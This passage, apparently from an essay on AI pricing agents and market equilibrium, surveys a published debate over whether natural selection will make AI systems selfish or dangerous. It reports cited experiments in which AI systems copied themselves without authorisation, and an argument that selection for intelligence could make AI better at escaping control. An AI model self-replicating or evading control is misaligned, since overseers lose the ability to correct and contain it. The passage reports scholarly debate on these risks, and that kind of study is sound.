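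Retraining therefore makes convergence much more plausible in this game, but the agent's weights are then frozen only between updates. The justification for equilibrium comes from gradient learning, not from selection among models, and has the same limits. In matching pennies, two vendors that retrained their agents every night could still cycle around the equilibrium without reaching it.

### The dispute over Darwinian selection

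Researchers disagree about whether model releases and market competition count as evolution in Darwin's sense. They mainly dispute whether AI systems will become selfish or dangerous, but the disagreement also bears on which traits help a model compete. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection acts on AI systems because they vary and compete. He argued that companies and governments would adopt whatever agents gave them an advantage, and that selfish agents would tend to spread.

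In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Developers choose which systems to copy, borrow ideas from competitors, and redesign systems in large steps. Boudry and Friederich compare this to dog breeding, where people have often selected for obedience. They also point out that competition between airlines has made flying safer because passengers and regulators wanted safety.

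In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. They warned that current trends could soon produce AI systems capable of evolving. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they think the comparison with domestic animals is misleading because breeders have made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI systems for intelligence could make them better at escaping control.

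In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that the examples of self-improving AI still depend on goals set by people. In one example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, programs rewrite their own code, but coding tests chosen by researchers largely determine which versions survive. Müller and colleagues had objected that thousands of independent users can each select and modify open models, but Boudry answered that this is still breeding, done by many breeders.

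In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without authorisation. They also argued that people can judge complex systems only by their visible behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that animal breeders had long worked without understanding genetics. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh asked for measurable criteria to decide when a system can evolve.

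In the ink market, what selection rewards matters more than whether it is blind. Shop owners who carefully compared profits could push the market towards equilibrium as effectively as bankruptcies could. But buyers who mainly want an obedient and helpful assistant would select for those traits, which may not make it better at setting prices. As with other rare failures, selection can't remove agents that would respond badly to a price war if no rival ever starts one.

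Developers might also skip the trial and error by working out how rivals' agents will price and designing their own to respond. This could produce an equilibrium much faster than selection would, or even before the agents enter the market. But the justification for equilibrium would then rest on the developers' reasoning, and each developer would have to predict correctly how agents that competitors have not yet released will behave.
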